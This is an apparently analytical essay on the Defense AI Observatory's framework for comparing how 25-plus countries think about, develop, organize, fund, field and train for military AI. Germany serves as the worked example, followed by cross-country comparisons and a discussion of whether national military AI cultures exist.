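# The Defense AI Observatory's framework for comparing how countries approach military AI

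## The Defense AI Observatory and what it compares

The Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) is a research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, a university of the German armed forces. Its researchers study how armed forces around the world use artificial intelligence, from predicting when a truck will need a new gearbox to steering a drone onto a target. Since 2022 they have produced a series of reports, each on one country. Every author answers the same six questions: how the country thinks about military AI, develops it, organizes for it, funds it, fields it and trains people to use it.

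The shared questions let a reader compare countries, such as France with Iran or Singapore with Sweden. They also raise the harder question of whether countries have characteristic ways of adopting military AI, or whether the differences result from money, threats and technical skill.

### The observatory and its series

DAIO's two directors are Gary Schaal and Heiko Borchert. Schaal holds the university's chair of political theory, which hosts the observatory. Borchert runs a consultancy on strategic affairs. *Heiko Borchert*, a profile by the Estonian think tank ICDS, says he was instrumental in several export campaigns by major European defense companies.

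In *Master and Servant*, DAIO's study of Germany, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2023) describe three work streams. One covers culture, concept development and organizational change in military innovation. Another covers present and future conflicts and what armed forces learn from them, especially about the use of new technology. The third covers how new technologies affect the defense industry. DAIO also belongs to GhostPlay, a German research project on AI-supported tactical decisions. The trade outlet hartpunkt reported in *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) that the project's partners were still presenting new work in Berlin in November 2026.

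DAIO first commissioned the country studies from outside experts and its own staff. Two years later, *The Very Long Game* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2024) collected 25 of them in updated and shortened form. Fourteen of the countries belong to NATO or the European Union: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Turkey and ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Greece, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Estonia). The other eleven are Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine. The book includes no African or Latin American countries. The editors wanted established arms exporters as well as newcomers, countries at war, and countries that others might take as a model.

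The series has since continued. *An underdeveloped strategic necessity* (Ali, 2025) covers Pakistan, and other studies cover Poland, the Arab Gulf states and Indonesia. *Controlled adaptation and integration* (Fiott, 2026) covers Belgium, and *Fragmented efforts* (Moralez and Rivas, 2026) covers Brazil, partly filling the gap in the series' coverage of Latin America. The latest study, *Small force, big data* (Steff, July 2026), covers New Zealand.

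DAIO numbers all its reports in one series, including some that aren't part of any country comparison, so the number 35 on Steff's study is not a count of countries. For instance, *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023), number 10 in the series, is about using an engineering standard to build the leadership principles of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, into AI.

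### What other writers had left out

Borchert, who wrote the introduction to the 2024 book, sorts the earlier literature into three groups and finds something missing in each.

The largest group consists of general books on AI and war, such as Paul Scharre's *Army of None* and *Four Battlegrounds* or Kenneth Payne's *I, Warbot*, together with a good deal of writing on arms races and arms control. Borchert's complaint is that most of these authors look at only a few countries and mix examples of what armed forces do now with guesses about what AI will do later. (Payne went on to write DAIO's chapter on the United Kingdom, so the two camps are not strangers.)

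More specialized authors ask what AI adds in a particular military setting. Sam Tangredi and George Galdorisi, for example, edited a book on naval warfare, and Erik Lin-Greenberg examined how AI affects decisions within a coalition. Such work can explain what an operator gains from a system, but it is less useful for explaining why one navy buys the system and another does not.

Earlier work had already covered several countries' approaches to military AI. Nicholas Wright's 2019 collection includes China and Russia, but has no common scheme for comparing them. Michael Raska and Richard Bitzinger came closer to a systematic comparison in 2023, with case studies of the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and a single chapter on all of Europe. DAIO adds breadth by giving countries such as Estonia and Greece their own chapters. Its fixed set of questions is a larger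 contribution, because authors must address topics such as funding and training even when the information isn't public.

The questions range so widely because Borchert believes a new technology changes how a force fights only when its concepts, culture and organization change too. He therefore treats defense AI as a social matter as much as a technical one. He looks for ideas about how to use the technology, people and companies who push those ideas through the hierarchy, institutions that help or block them, and resources.

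Canada is strong in AI research, and its government funds defense AI generously. Yet Robert Engen, who wrote the Canadian chapter of *The Very Long Game* (2024), expects small projects scattered across separate commands, with almost no lessons shared between them. He attributes this to the structure, history and culture of the Canadian forces, and explicitly rules out technical shortcomings as the cause. A ranking of countries by research output would have placed Canada near the top without showing these problems.

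### What counts as defense AI

Defense AI is DAIO's term for artificial intelligence used by armed forces, from maintenance software to weapons. Most of the forces in the book follow some version of the US Department of Defense's 2018 definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Borchert notes that nearly all the same forces insist that people must always control the machine, which fits awkwardly with a definition based on machines taking over human thinking. He considers a definition from the technologist Christian Brandlhuber less contentious. It describes AI as hardware and software that reason their way to solutions nobody programmed in advance.

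Either wording covers many techniques, and Borchert matches several of them to military jobs. Programs can look for anomalies in unlabeled data. They can also learn from examples that people have labeled, which is how most image and speech recognition works. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and learns from the results, so it suits problems where the order of actions matters. Several programs can also interact to develop a joint approach, for instance to assigning sensors and weapons to targets.

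A label as broad as "AI" can make countries hard to compare, because one ministry may count a piece of logistics software as AI while a neighboring country's does not. Wood (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, objects that the word lumps together very different military systems. Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, finds that governments, armed forces, companies and civil society still lack common definitions and data.

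To bring some order to the field, Borchert borrows a scheme of three waves from DARPA, the US defense research agency.

- First-wave AI applies rules that human experts have written down. A maintenance program that grounds an aircraft whenever oil pressure falls below a set figure would qualify.
- Second-wave AI learns statistical patterns from data. A typical case is a neural network that has seen thousands of labeled photographs of tanks and can then pick one out in drone footage.
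- Third-wave AI reasons in context and weighs the consequences of its own actions and of an opponent's. Picture an air-defense program that holds back a missile now because it expects a more dangerous attack in ten minutes.

The air-defense case shows why Borchert thinks the third wave matters. Tactical decisions come in sequences, where a shot fired early cannot be fired again and doing nothing can also close off options. A Markov decision process is one mathematical model for such problems. It consists of the possible situations, the possible actions, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation, and a reward for the results. The program then searches for the policy, or rule for choosing an action in every situation, with the highest expected reward over the whole sequence. The action with the highest immediate reward may be a poor choice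 over the whole sequence.

He also argues that armed forces have little data, unlike consumer technology companies, whose users hand it over in return for services. The data armed forces do have describes past operations, but an enemy will try something new and will also jam their sensors. He therefore thinks second-wave methods suit the commercial world better than the battlefield.

GhostPlay gives some idea of what he hopes for. *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, describes more than 1.2 million simulated runs in which small air-launched drones attacked ground-based air defenses. Swarms of 12 to 16 drones that divided tasks among themselves were more likely to succeed than swarms of 100 that could not. In May 2024, the team transferred parts of the tactics to a real drone swarm. The result is interesting, but most of the evidence comes from simulation and from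 people with a stake in the approach.

The third wave is harder to define than the other two. Borchert credits it with "full situational awareness", which is more an aspiration than a test that an existing system could pass or fail. The scheme also predates today's large language models. These learn from data, as second-wave systems do, but can plan over many steps, so it is not obvious which wave they belong to.

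Almost every country study also uses the term "in the loop", which means that a machine cannot complete an action, such as firing at a target, until a person approves it. Under a looser arrangement, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. Masuhr and Schaal (2026) write in *Die Einschläge kommen näher* that the international debate has moved away from requiring a human in the loop and toward "meaningful human control". The United States refers to appropriate levels of human judgment, while Germany and France use their own formula, which combines judgment with control. Governments can agree on the principle but still disagree about what a soldier has to do before a weapon fires.

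Public opinion is no clearer. In a survey of German adults between August and December 2025, Masuhr and Schaal found that 87 percent favored keeping human control over AI systems, but 76 percent also agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should come before misgivings about autonomous systems. These preferences can conflict, since robots at the front may need more autonomy to be effective. Respondents also may not all have meant the same thing by control. So when two countries both say they keep a human in the loop, that is weak evidence that they do the same thing in practice.

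### Where culture comes in

Strategic culture is a country's lasting beliefs and habits about the use of force, which scholars use to explain its military choices. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) is a standard work on how it affects new technology. Adamsky defines strategic culture as the beliefs, assumptions and ways of behaving that a community draws from common experience and accepted stories, and that influence which ends and means it considers appropriate for security.

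As evidence, Adamsky compares how three countries responded to the arrival of precision weapons and computer networks late in the Cold War. Soviet theorists saw early how these would change warfare, but Soviet industry struggled to build them. The Americans built them and worked out the theory years later. The Israelis used them in combat before they had much of a theory. He attributes these three sequences to differences in culture. People looking for national styles in military AI are looking for a similar pattern.

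DAIO itself uses the idea more loosely. "Culture" is the first word in the description of its first work stream, and the library record for the 2024 book has "Strategic Culture" among its keywords. Several authors also use culture to explain their findings, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In the German study, Borchert and colleagues use "strategic culture" to mean a national culture, roughly as Adamsky does. They argue that Germany puts more weight on whether society accepts military power than on what that power achieves, and that its armed forces therefore adopt AI cautiously. Andreas Graae uses the term similarly for Denmark, where he attributes a preference for hardware over software to lasting strategic cultures and buying habits.

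Other chapters of *The Very Long Game* are about organizational culture. Lauren Kahn finds a preference for proven methods in the US Department of Defense, and Sami Järvinen thinks the Finnish forces would have to become more open to experimentation before AI could change how they fight. Alastair Finlan points to the unusually close relations between soldiers and civilians in Sweden. These explanations may all be right, but they differ in kind, since a ministry can reform its habits within a few years and nobody can reform a nation's memory of a world war.

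In his introduction, Borchert leaves the role of culture unclear. He lists it among the things that must change if armed forces are to innovate, and he cites Adamsky for a point about Israel. But he never defines culture as a variable, and it is not one of the six questions. He sorts the 25 countries by strategic motive, the partners and rivals who influence them, and whether they see AI as a complement to people or as a route to machine autonomy.

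To treat culture as a variable, he would have needed a definition and a way to observe a country's culture separately from its AI policy. Otherwise the reasoning easily becomes circular: a country is cautious about AI because its culture is cautious, and the evidence for that culture is how the country handles AI. The German study avoids the worst of this by tracing the culture to the country's history after 1945, long before anyone had an AI policy, but not every chapter has such independent evidence.

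The phrase "military AI culture" does not seem to be DAIO's own, since it appears in neither Borchert's introduction nor the observatory's description of its work. It is still a useful name for a country's characteristic way of understanding and adopting defense AI, as distinct from its budget or level of technology. If such cultures exist, two countries with similar budgets, enemies and engineers should still approach defense AI in recognizably different ways.

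## How a country study is written, with Germany as the example

A DAIO country study has six main chapters, one for each question. Borchert based the questions loosely on DOTMLPFI, a checklist that military planners use to make sure a new weapon arrives with everything else it needs. The letters stand for doctrine, organization, training, materiel (equipment), leadership, personnel, facilities and interoperability.

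Doctrine corresponds to how a force thinks about AI. Materiel covers two questions, because systems in development and systems in service require different evidence. Organization and leadership share a chapter, as do training and personnel. Facilities and interoperability have no chapter of their own, so a country study has to cover data centers and shared networks in other chapters. Funding has its own chapter, although it isn't one of these categories.

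*Master and Servant*, the study of Germany, is a good example because it explains much of its method. Borchert and colleagues interviewed more than a dozen senior officers and industry experts, all anonymous. The findings describe Germany in early 2023.

### Thinking and developing

In the chapter on thinking, an author has to find out what the armed forces want from AI and where their ideas come from. Most of the evidence comes from strategies and doctrine papers, where it is easy to mistake borrowed vocabulary for a plan. Interviews can show which of those papers people follow.

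The German government's 2018 AI strategy and its 2020 update did not cover defense. The defense ministry did so in a 2019 concept paper, which was mostly about efficiency, speed and better processes, and in which it wrote that the Bundeswehr was not driving innovation in AI. Borchert and colleagues could not tell from the paper which military capabilities AI should improve, or by how much. The army's own 2019 paper was bolder and took up the American idea of "hyperwar", combat at machine speed. Anyone who read only that paper would have thought Germany far more ambitious than it was. The navy, which was short of money, had barely started on AI.

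The chapter on development covers which projects exist, who runs them and what military problem they address. Useful sources include contracts, research programs, company announcements and demonstrations. An author can easily mistake the projects they happen to know about for a country's priorities. Germany had published no roadmap for defense AI, so the German study covers more than a dozen projects chosen to show the variety.

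One of them, MITA, is a network of sensors that tracks enemy troops in real time. The Bundeswehr's IT company BWI and the startup Helsing demonstrated it in late 2022. A follow-on project, Eastern Flank, was to pass target data automatically to weapons. The navy was working with the university in Hamburg on software that classifies underwater sounds. Planners of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project, had identified eight uses for AI.

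The only project that the authors list purely under weapon effects is Wild Hornets, which develops tactics for swarms of air-launched drones. The GhostPlay team works on it, and GhostPlay's partners include Borchert's consultancy. This involvement gives the authors good access, but it also gives Borchert a commercial interest in the field they are assessing.

The German study also covered institutions that stay out of defense work. More than 70 German universities had adopted a "civil clause", a voluntary commitment not to do defense research. The German Research Center for AI, which has worked on AI since the late 1980s, did no defense work either.

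### Organizing and funding

An author writing about organization needs to know who can start a project, who can stop it and who has to cooperate. Organization charts and directives show only formal powers, so interviews matter a great deal. The usual mistake is to assume that a new office has real influence.

In Germany, the defense ministry's Cyber/IT directorate set the digital agenda, while its Planning directorate employed the leading desk officer for defense AI, who also chaired an informal network. The army, navy and air force were fairly free to follow their own digital plans, which led to what the study calls "local kingdoms" that shared too little information. The air force had a single desk officer for AI. Plans for military computing clouds also overlapped, with one for the whole Bundeswehr, others for the future aircraft and tank programs, and another that would come with the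 American F-35 fighter.

Funding is often the hardest question, because a defense budget may have no separate line for AI. Budget laws, project budgets and interviews help, but the author has to separate AI from the networks, computers and general research listed alongside it. Germany's €100 billion special defense fund, created in 2022, earmarked €422 million for research, development and AI combined. The 2023 installment was only €16 million, of which the authors guessed a few million was for AI.

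They estimated that the ministry spent about €50 million a year on defense AI software, based on the following items:

- €5 million to €7.5 million a year for three projects at the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg
- about €5 million a year for MissionLab, a center for testing mission technology at the Bundeswehr university in Munich
- a "lower two-digit million amount" for a new weapon system linked to FCAS, which was a guess
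- the few million from the special fund
- a reserve for projects they did not know about

If the guess for the weapon system means €10 million to €30 million, the named items add up to between €21 million and €47 million. The reserve could then be anything from less than a tenth of the total to more than half. One of the three Hamburg projects is GhostPlay, and another develops diagnostic software for the International Space Station, which hardly counts as defense AI. The authors call their figure rough. It is good evidence that Germany was spending tens of millions of euros rather than hundreds of millions, but of little else.

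### Fielding and training

The chapter on fielding covers what soldiers use now. The best evidence is delivery records and accounts from users. The easiest mistake to make, and probably the most serious in the whole study, is to count a development project, a test or an order as a system in service. Even the German chapter mixes examples from these stages, so it helps to sort them by stage.

| Stage in early 2023 | Examples |
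|---|---|
| In use | Preview, which searches public sources for signs of a coming crisis; IRIS-T air-to-air missiles, which use image processing to recognize decoys; medical and warehouse software |
| Chosen for purchase | Radar warning receivers with AI for NH90 helicopters |
| Demonstrated or under evaluation | Radar that detects people through walls; an app that suggests uniform sizes |

Preview is the best documented of these. It uses more than 60 indicators, and users can trace an assessment back to its sources. But it did not yet combine public information with classified intelligence. IRIS-T is a borderline case because, according to the study, AI is hard to separate from ordinary automation in existing weapons.

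"Training for defense AI" can mean teaching people about AI, using AI to teach people, or training the algorithms themselves. Curricula, course lists and exercise reports are the natural sources. An author can easily spend the whole chapter on software without establishing whether soldiers understand the systems they will use.

The German chapter describes several kinds of AI education and training. The staff college planned to add AI to its curriculum in autumn 2024, and the university in Hamburg was preparing degrees in AI. The army was exploring software that adapts lessons to each learner's progress. The air force had bought a commercial air-power game and was using the data to train algorithms. The navy did not use AI for training. Most of this work was still in preparation, so there was little to report about what anyone had learned.

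### Four elements across the chapters

Borchert looks for the same four things in all six chapters: ideas, their champions, institutions and resources. In Germany, "software-defined defense" shows how the four interact. The idea is to separate a weapon's software from its hardware, so that the armed forces can keep improving old equipment. Its champion was General Michael Vetter, the ministry's chief information officer, who pointed to a Ukrainian app that helped howitzer crews fire quickly and move before the enemy could hit back.

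The obstacles to the idea appear outside the chapter on thinking. One is institutional. A weapon's original manufacturer remains responsible for it even if another company changes the software, and so can resist the change. As for resources, about a fifth of the special fund was to go to digital infrastructure, but most defense research money came as part of large procurement projects.

### Acceptance before effects

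Borchert and colleagues call Germany's strategic culture "input-driven" because Germany prefers acceptable policies to effective ones. The inputs are the values, interests and approvals that go into a decision, and the output is what the armed forces can then do.

The German study gives two causes for the country's "structural pacifism". One is the lessons West Germany drew from the Nazi past, such as "never again war". The other is a decision process with so many ministries, parties and parliamentary groups that officials design a proposal to win agreement before any committee discusses it. Joseph Verbovszky, who co-wrote the study, had already written a doctoral thesis on structural pacifism, so he may have been inclined to see it everywhere.

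Two interviewees' explanations of their own choices show acceptance influencing decisions, but each case depends on a single anonymous source. Based on one interview, the study reports that shared battlefield maps were an attractive use of AI because they were inconspicuous, which left the Bundeswehr free to experiment. The other interviewee said the purpose of defense AI was "humanitarian precision", which the study interprets as a way to make the armed forces legitimate in the eyes of politicians. The civil clauses are firmer evidence because they are public and show institutions outside the ministry refusing military research, however useful it might be.

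Other findings are consistent with the diagnosis but give it little support. Most of the projects concerned command and reconnaissance, which are easier to defend in public than weapons. But the projects were chosen to show variety, so their proportions are weak evidence. The navy was behind because of budget cuts, and the air force's muddled responsibilities could occur in any bureaucracy. Eastern Flank counts against the diagnosis, since its purpose was to get targets to weapons faster.

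### The same questions in the United States

*Risky Incrementalism* (Kahn, 2023) has the same six chapters but fills them with very different material. Her chapter on thinking is mainly about competition with China. Her chapter on organizing divides recent history into three periods. Project Maven, a small team set up in 2017, used AI to find objects in drone video and had models working in combat operations within a year. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center followed in 2018, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022.

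Yet Kahn also finds that adoption in the United States, which is not a pacifist country, is slow and comes in small steps. The US Air Force and Navy developed experimental autonomous aircraft that could land on carriers and refuel in the air. The Air Force left the program because it saw the aircraft as a threat to its F-35 fighter, and the Navy later canceled the program. Kahn blames complicated procurement, scattered data, a shortage of skilled people and a preference for proven equipment. In the early 1960s a new technology took about five years to get from the laboratory to the armed forces, and now it can take a decade or more.

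This makes Germany's small steps weak evidence of pacifism. Maven was also a reconnaissance project, so a preference for reconnaissance proves little. If Germany differs, it differs in why its officials move slowly, so the argument depends much more on the interviews than on the list of projects.

### Germany since 2023

Some of the German findings are now out of date. The defense ministry (BMVg) has a new AI concept, which took effect on April 9, 2026. The first of three aims in BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is to make the armed forces better able to prevail on a digital battlefield. The ministry wants to overwhelm enemy commanders by combining AI and weapons in new ways at short notice. Officials must also weigh the risks of *not* using AI, including inferiority to an enemy.

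Germany's position on human control has also become more flexible. In 2023, the belief that a human must always be in the loop dominated German political debate. BMVg now distinguishes human control from human interaction, and states that not every use of a weapon requires interaction. Less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. People must still set the mission's aim, types of target, duration and area, and take responsibility for using the weapon. Germany still supports international efforts to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons, which the ministry defines narrowly as weapons that act without any human influence or control and are designed mainly to kill people.

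The ministry and everything under it now have a chief AI officer, the Bundeswehr has another, and a council is meant to coordinate them. The council does not replace existing responsibilities, so local power centers may well survive. Everyone with access to Bundeswehr IT is to receive basic AI training, with more for regular users, leaders and specialists. Staff in critical areas must also practice working without AI. Money for shared AI systems should come mostly from one program, Analytics & Simulation, but the ministry does not say how much. Software-defined defense now has a central role, and Vetter heads the department that approved the concept.

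The concept is a plan, so it contains much less information about fielding. BMVg writes that the work of exploiting AI's potential has only just begun.

This is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis, because a lasting culture should not change much in three years and the new aims are largely about military effects. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have changed what Germans find acceptable without making acceptance any less important. Even a ministry that cared most about acceptance would write a bolder concept once the public allowed it.

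### What the German public accepts

None of the six questions covers public opinion, even though the German diagnosis is largely about what society will accept. The 2023 study's evidence on this came from history, official documents and interviews. The survey by Masuhr and Schaal is more direct evidence. For it, the polling company Civey questioned 2,500 people nationwide online, using quotas and weighting, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

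Large majorities wanted to keep human control and put soldiers' lives first. Just over half of the respondents also thought it important for Germany to have its own military AI, and fewer than one in five disagreed. Only a quarter wanted to ban AI in weapons altogether. When asked about autonomous weapons, 41 percent were opposed and 27 percent were in favor. When the question was explicitly about machines deciding to kill, opposition was about ten points higher and support about ten points lower.

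These people seem willing to accept a good deal of effective military AI if it keeps German soldiers alive, and much less if it kills on its own. Similarly, Borchert and colleagues found in 2023 that most German projects aimed to help soldiers survive rather than to make weapons deadlier. Perhaps officials had judged the public mood fairly well. But the survey came more than two years after the study, so it cannot show that opinion shaped those projects. It also did not cover how officials weigh acceptance against military effect, which is what the diagnosis is about.

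Some of the caution may come from a general dislike of machines making life-and-death decisions and have little to do with the armed forces. In the same survey, 49 percent viewed AI favorably as an aid to medical diagnosis, but 43 percent had a negative view of using it to decide on life support, more than had a positive one.

Masuhr and Schaal argue that the Bundeswehr, as an army under parliamentary control, needs citizens to accept its use of AI and should explain that use much better. Acceptance is as central to their advice as the 2023 study found it to be in German policy. A survey of Germans alone cannot show whether this emphasis is specific to Germany.

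## How the countries are compared, and whether distinct cultures appear

In his introduction to *The Very Long Game*, Borchert sorts the 25 countries under each of the six questions. His groupings describe the countries as they were in late 2023 and early 2024. The most important ones concern why armed forces want AI, whose example they follow, how much they want machines to do alone, and what kind of AI they develop.

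### Four ways to sort 25 countries

Some countries want defense AI because of a threat. China and the United States are the clearest examples, since each sees the other as its main challenger. Borchert also includes Russia and Ukraine, Greece and Turkey, Israel, India, and Iran in this group, along with Japan and South Korea, which both worry about China and North Korea.

Other countries fear missing out. France and Italy are established arms exporters that could lose ground to competitors, and Denmark wants to remain useful to its allies. A third group, which includes the Netherlands, sees AI mainly as a capability multiplier that makes existing forces better at what they already do. Countries in the first two groups share this view but also have a more pressing reason. Greece has both of those reasons, and Taiwan has all three motives.

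Borchert then asks who shapes each country's thinking, and finds that for most it is either partners or rivals. American allies in Asia look to the United States, while European ones also look to NATO and the EU. China and the United States watch each other. A few countries fit neither description. France tries to develop its own approach, and Sweden's ideas come largely from "total defense", its policy of preparing the whole society for war.

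The third grouping separates human-centric approaches, in which AI complements people, from technology-centric ones, in which it is a route to machines that act and coordinate with each other on their own. Most countries were human-centric, but Turkey and Ukraine were moving toward machine autonomy. Ukraine had a practical reason, because jamming kept cutting the radio links between pilots and drones. Borchert considers several other countries undecided, including Greece, Iran, Russia and Singapore.

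Finally, he separates data-driven AI (the second wave in DARPA's scheme) from context-aware AI (the third). Almost every country was developing data-driven AI. Only the United States had officially explored the military benefits of context-aware AI, through DARPA's programs, although Turkey leaned slightly toward it.

### The two-by-two matrix

Borchert combines the last two groupings into a matrix with four boxes. The examples here are invented to show what each box means.

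| | Data-driven | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-centric** | A drone recognizes a type of tank it has learned and attacks without a radio link | A swarm works out its own tactics and changes them during the fight |
| **Human-centric** | Software finds tanks in drone video, and an officer decides what to do | Software advises a commander to hold fire now because a larger attack is likely |

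Borchert puts all 25 countries in the bottom left box and focuses mostly on which of them might leave it. He considers the United States the most likely to move toward context-aware AI, and points to Replicator, an American plan to overwhelm an enemy with swarms of uncrewed systems. He thinks China would then probably follow so as not to fall behind. China was already experimenting with large language models that command swarms, though Borchert doubts that these would produce forward-looking tactics that an enemy would find hard to copy.

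Ukraine, Israel and Turkey seemed most likely to give machines more autonomy, and Iran and South Korea were also candidates. Part of Iran's reason was that it came to see autonomy as a way to avoid human error after one of its air-defense batteries shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake in 2020.

A country's move up the matrix would be fairly easy to notice, because its forces would let weapons attack without a person's approval. A move to the right would be harder to recognize, because the definition of third-wave AI is so loose.

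### Organizing, fielding and training

Countries organized for defense AI in three main ways. The United States and France set up teams for particular projects. India, the United Kingdom and several others created new AI offices, usually in the defense ministry. Finland, Turkey and Australia mostly relied on organizations they already had.

France's experience shows that a new organization can fail at its main purpose. ARTEMIS.IA was a partnership between the government and companies to build tools for analyzing large amounts of military data. France wanted the companies to compete so that it could choose the best proposals, but loopholes in the partnership's design let the companies avoid competing.

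The most common use of AI in the field was in uncrewed systems for surveillance and reconnaissance, followed by target detection and data analysis. Almost half the countries also used it for maintenance, logistics and simulated training. Most introduced AI through experiments or single projects, few of which became regular procurement programs.

Countries also acquired AI by buying foreign weapons that contain it, which Borchert calls "learning by procuring". In May 2023 Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defense organization, said Israel would put its air-defense algorithms "inside the Finnish command and control". Borchert wonders how much say a buyer has in adjusting such software. Imported AI also complicates the search for national styles, because it partly reflects the choices of the country that built it.

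About a third of the countries trained only military personnel to work with AI, and a similar number also trained civilian defense staff. Only Russia focused on soldiers, civilian staff and the defense industry together. It assigned conscripts to "military scientific units" and expected them to go on to work in military research institutes or as experts in the armed forces.

### Greece and Turkey

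Greece and Turkey are both in NATO, and each cites a threat from its neighborhood, but they are quite different on most other dimensions.

| | Greece | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Threat, and fear of missing out | Threat |
| Who shapes its thinking | Mainly Turkey, as a rival | Less the United States, more its own ambitions |
| People and machines | Undecided | Leaning toward machine autonomy |
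| Kind of AI | Data-driven | Data-driven, leaning slightly toward context-aware |
| Development | Combining sensor data, drones, ship maintenance | Uncrewed vehicles, swarms, decision support |
| Organization | Several offices, no single authority | Existing defense industry agency coordinates |
| Funding | Figures classified | Wants to spend more on AI research |
| Fielding | Imported drones and missiles, border surveillance | Uncrewed systems, border surveillance |
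| Training | Military and civilian defense staff | Military and defense industry workers |

The largest difference is that Turkey builds autonomous systems and Greece mostly buys them. According to Çağlar Kurç, who wrote the Turkish chapter, uncrewed aircraft have been a priority for Turkish AI since 2011 because Turkey believes that autonomous systems are the future of war. The defense company Havelsan sells products under the name "Digital Troops". Turkish engineers consider it easier to connect machines with each other than with people. Hamilton and Hepworth, in their *Book Review* for the *Australian Army Journal*, describe the Turkish idea as a first layer of control between machines, which helps people decide faster. Kurç expects people to remain essential to decisions for the foreseeable future.

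Greece started early with drones. Its first, the Pegasus, flew in 1982, and an improved version followed in 2005. But Greece underinvested in its armed forces between 2009 and 2018, just as Turkey was expanding its drone program. Greece then turned to Israel and the United States for drones to fill the gap, while looking for ways to involve Greek companies in its large foreign arms purchases. It also developed new drones at home and joined many EU research projects.

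The economic crisis explains much of this contrast, though a cultural explanation is also possible. The crisis does not explain why Greece had no strong drone industry before 2009. The Greek chapter mentions weak links between the armed forces and scientists, and the lack of a single office in charge. These are problems of organization more than of national belief.

Greece has since moved in Turkey's direction. The OECD's *Greece Launches AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons and Military 5G Network Programs* (2025) describes plans for autonomous weapons and AI-enabled command systems. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that a new defense innovation center, ELKAK, has €100 million in state funding and could attract another €560 million. It also says that government agencies, companies and the military still coordinate poorly.

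Turkey has also continued to develop military AI. According to SETA's *Türkiye's 2026 AI Strategy and the Logic of Middle Power Autonomy*, the government's 2026 program makes AI a foundation of defense modernization, with projects on autonomous platforms, coordinated drones and electronic warfare. Daily Sabah describes Havelsan's work on teams of crewed and uncrewed systems. Borchert had suggested that rivalry with Turkey could end Greece's indecision about autonomy. This seems to be happening, and if so, the rivalry is making the two countries more alike.

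### What the comparison found

Borchert's main finding is that all 25 countries shared one data-driven, human-centric paradigm. Most armed forces wanted AI to improve what they were already doing and had few specific goals beyond that. He found no country whose use of AI was overturning established ways of fighting, although such disruption is often visible only in retrospect. Nobody knew whether the advantage of going first would justify the risk.

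Emulation, or copying another country's concepts, organizations or systems, was widespread. South Korea explicitly modeled its planned defense AI center on American and British ones. Hamilton and Hepworth observe that most Western-aligned countries have something like a chief AI officer with a project office, as the United States does. Allies copy partly so that their forces can work with American ones. But copying can go wrong. Taiwan based an AI pilot on DARPA's AlphaDogfight, a contest between AI pilots in simulated air combat, and the chapter on Taiwan calls the result "far-reaching but conceptually ill-informed".

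Countries also study other models. Many NATO and EU members admire the software that Ukrainian volunteers have written for the war. Borchert warns that privacy laws would prevent most of them from combining data from as many sources as Ukraine does.

He was surprised that digital public services were a poor guide to military adoption. Estonia is famous for putting its government online, but its armed forces were skeptical of new technology and needed basic weapons quickly because of Russia. Taiwan's technology companies are among the best in the world, but they worked separately from the defense industry, so the armed forces gained little from them.

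Democracies and autocracies also faced similar obstacles. China, Iran and Russia have powerful military industries that can keep out ideas from civilian companies, and their leaders are reluctant to risk the survival of their regimes on immature technology. Borchert therefore warns against assuming that an autocrat can simply order the armed forces to adopt AI.

More recent evidence complicates this finding. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* summarizes a review by Georgetown University researchers of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. Many of the projects had short deadlines, which the researchers interpret as fast and fairly cheap experimentation. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks on the American side. China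 may well be better at starting projects, but this doesn't establish that its soldiers have more working AI, since procurement documents are poor evidence of what happens after delivery.

### The case for distinct cultures

The groups of countries differ in motive, organization and attitudes to autonomy. Comparing countries in similar circumstances is the most useful way to see whether culture explains these differences.

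Japan and South Korea are probably the best pair to compare in the book. Both are technologically advanced American allies with aging populations, and both worry about China and North Korea. South Korea made defense AI part of a national plan to become an "AI powerhouse". Its defense and science ministries share the cost, and each military service has units for trying out AI. In Japan, serious discussion began only around 2022, with a tiny budget and no special organization.

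Motohiro Tsuchiya, who wrote the Japanese chapter, attributes this to the "long shadow" of the Second World War. Public opinion, strategic culture and the habits of universities and companies reinforced each other, so researchers hesitated to work on anything with a military use. Germany, which was also defeated in the war, developed a similar reluctance, reflected in its civil clauses.

Japan and South Korea are an imperfect test of culture's influence because South Korea faces a more immediate threat. It shares a land border with North Korea and never signed a peace treaty with it. Tsuchiya also finds that Japanese hesitancy is weakening as the region becomes more dangerous, so culture may have delayed Japan's response without determining what it would be.

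Israel is harder to interpret. Inbar Dolinko and Liran Antebi call its approach an "organized mess" and trace it partly to an informal culture. But they also mention constant threats, military service that moves people and knowledge between the army and technology companies, and reliance on market forces. Another country with the same threats and conscription might be just as informal.

### Threat, manpower, alliances and money

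The shared paradigm is the simplest objection to the idea that distinct cultures exist. If 25 very different countries all have data-driven, human-centric AI, their cultures have not made much difference so far. But a matrix with only four boxes would not show most differences of style. Two armies can both keep a person in charge and still disagree about who that person should be or how much to trust the software.

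Circumstances explain many of the differences between countries. Estonia, Iran, Singapore and Taiwan all see AI and uncrewed systems as a way to save scarce manpower. They have little in common politically or culturally, so a shortage of soldiers explains this view better than a shared culture does. Denmark and Sweden might want more autonomy in their systems because they have large areas to watch. American allies adopt similar concepts so they can fight together. Greece bought its drones abroad after years of tight budgets.

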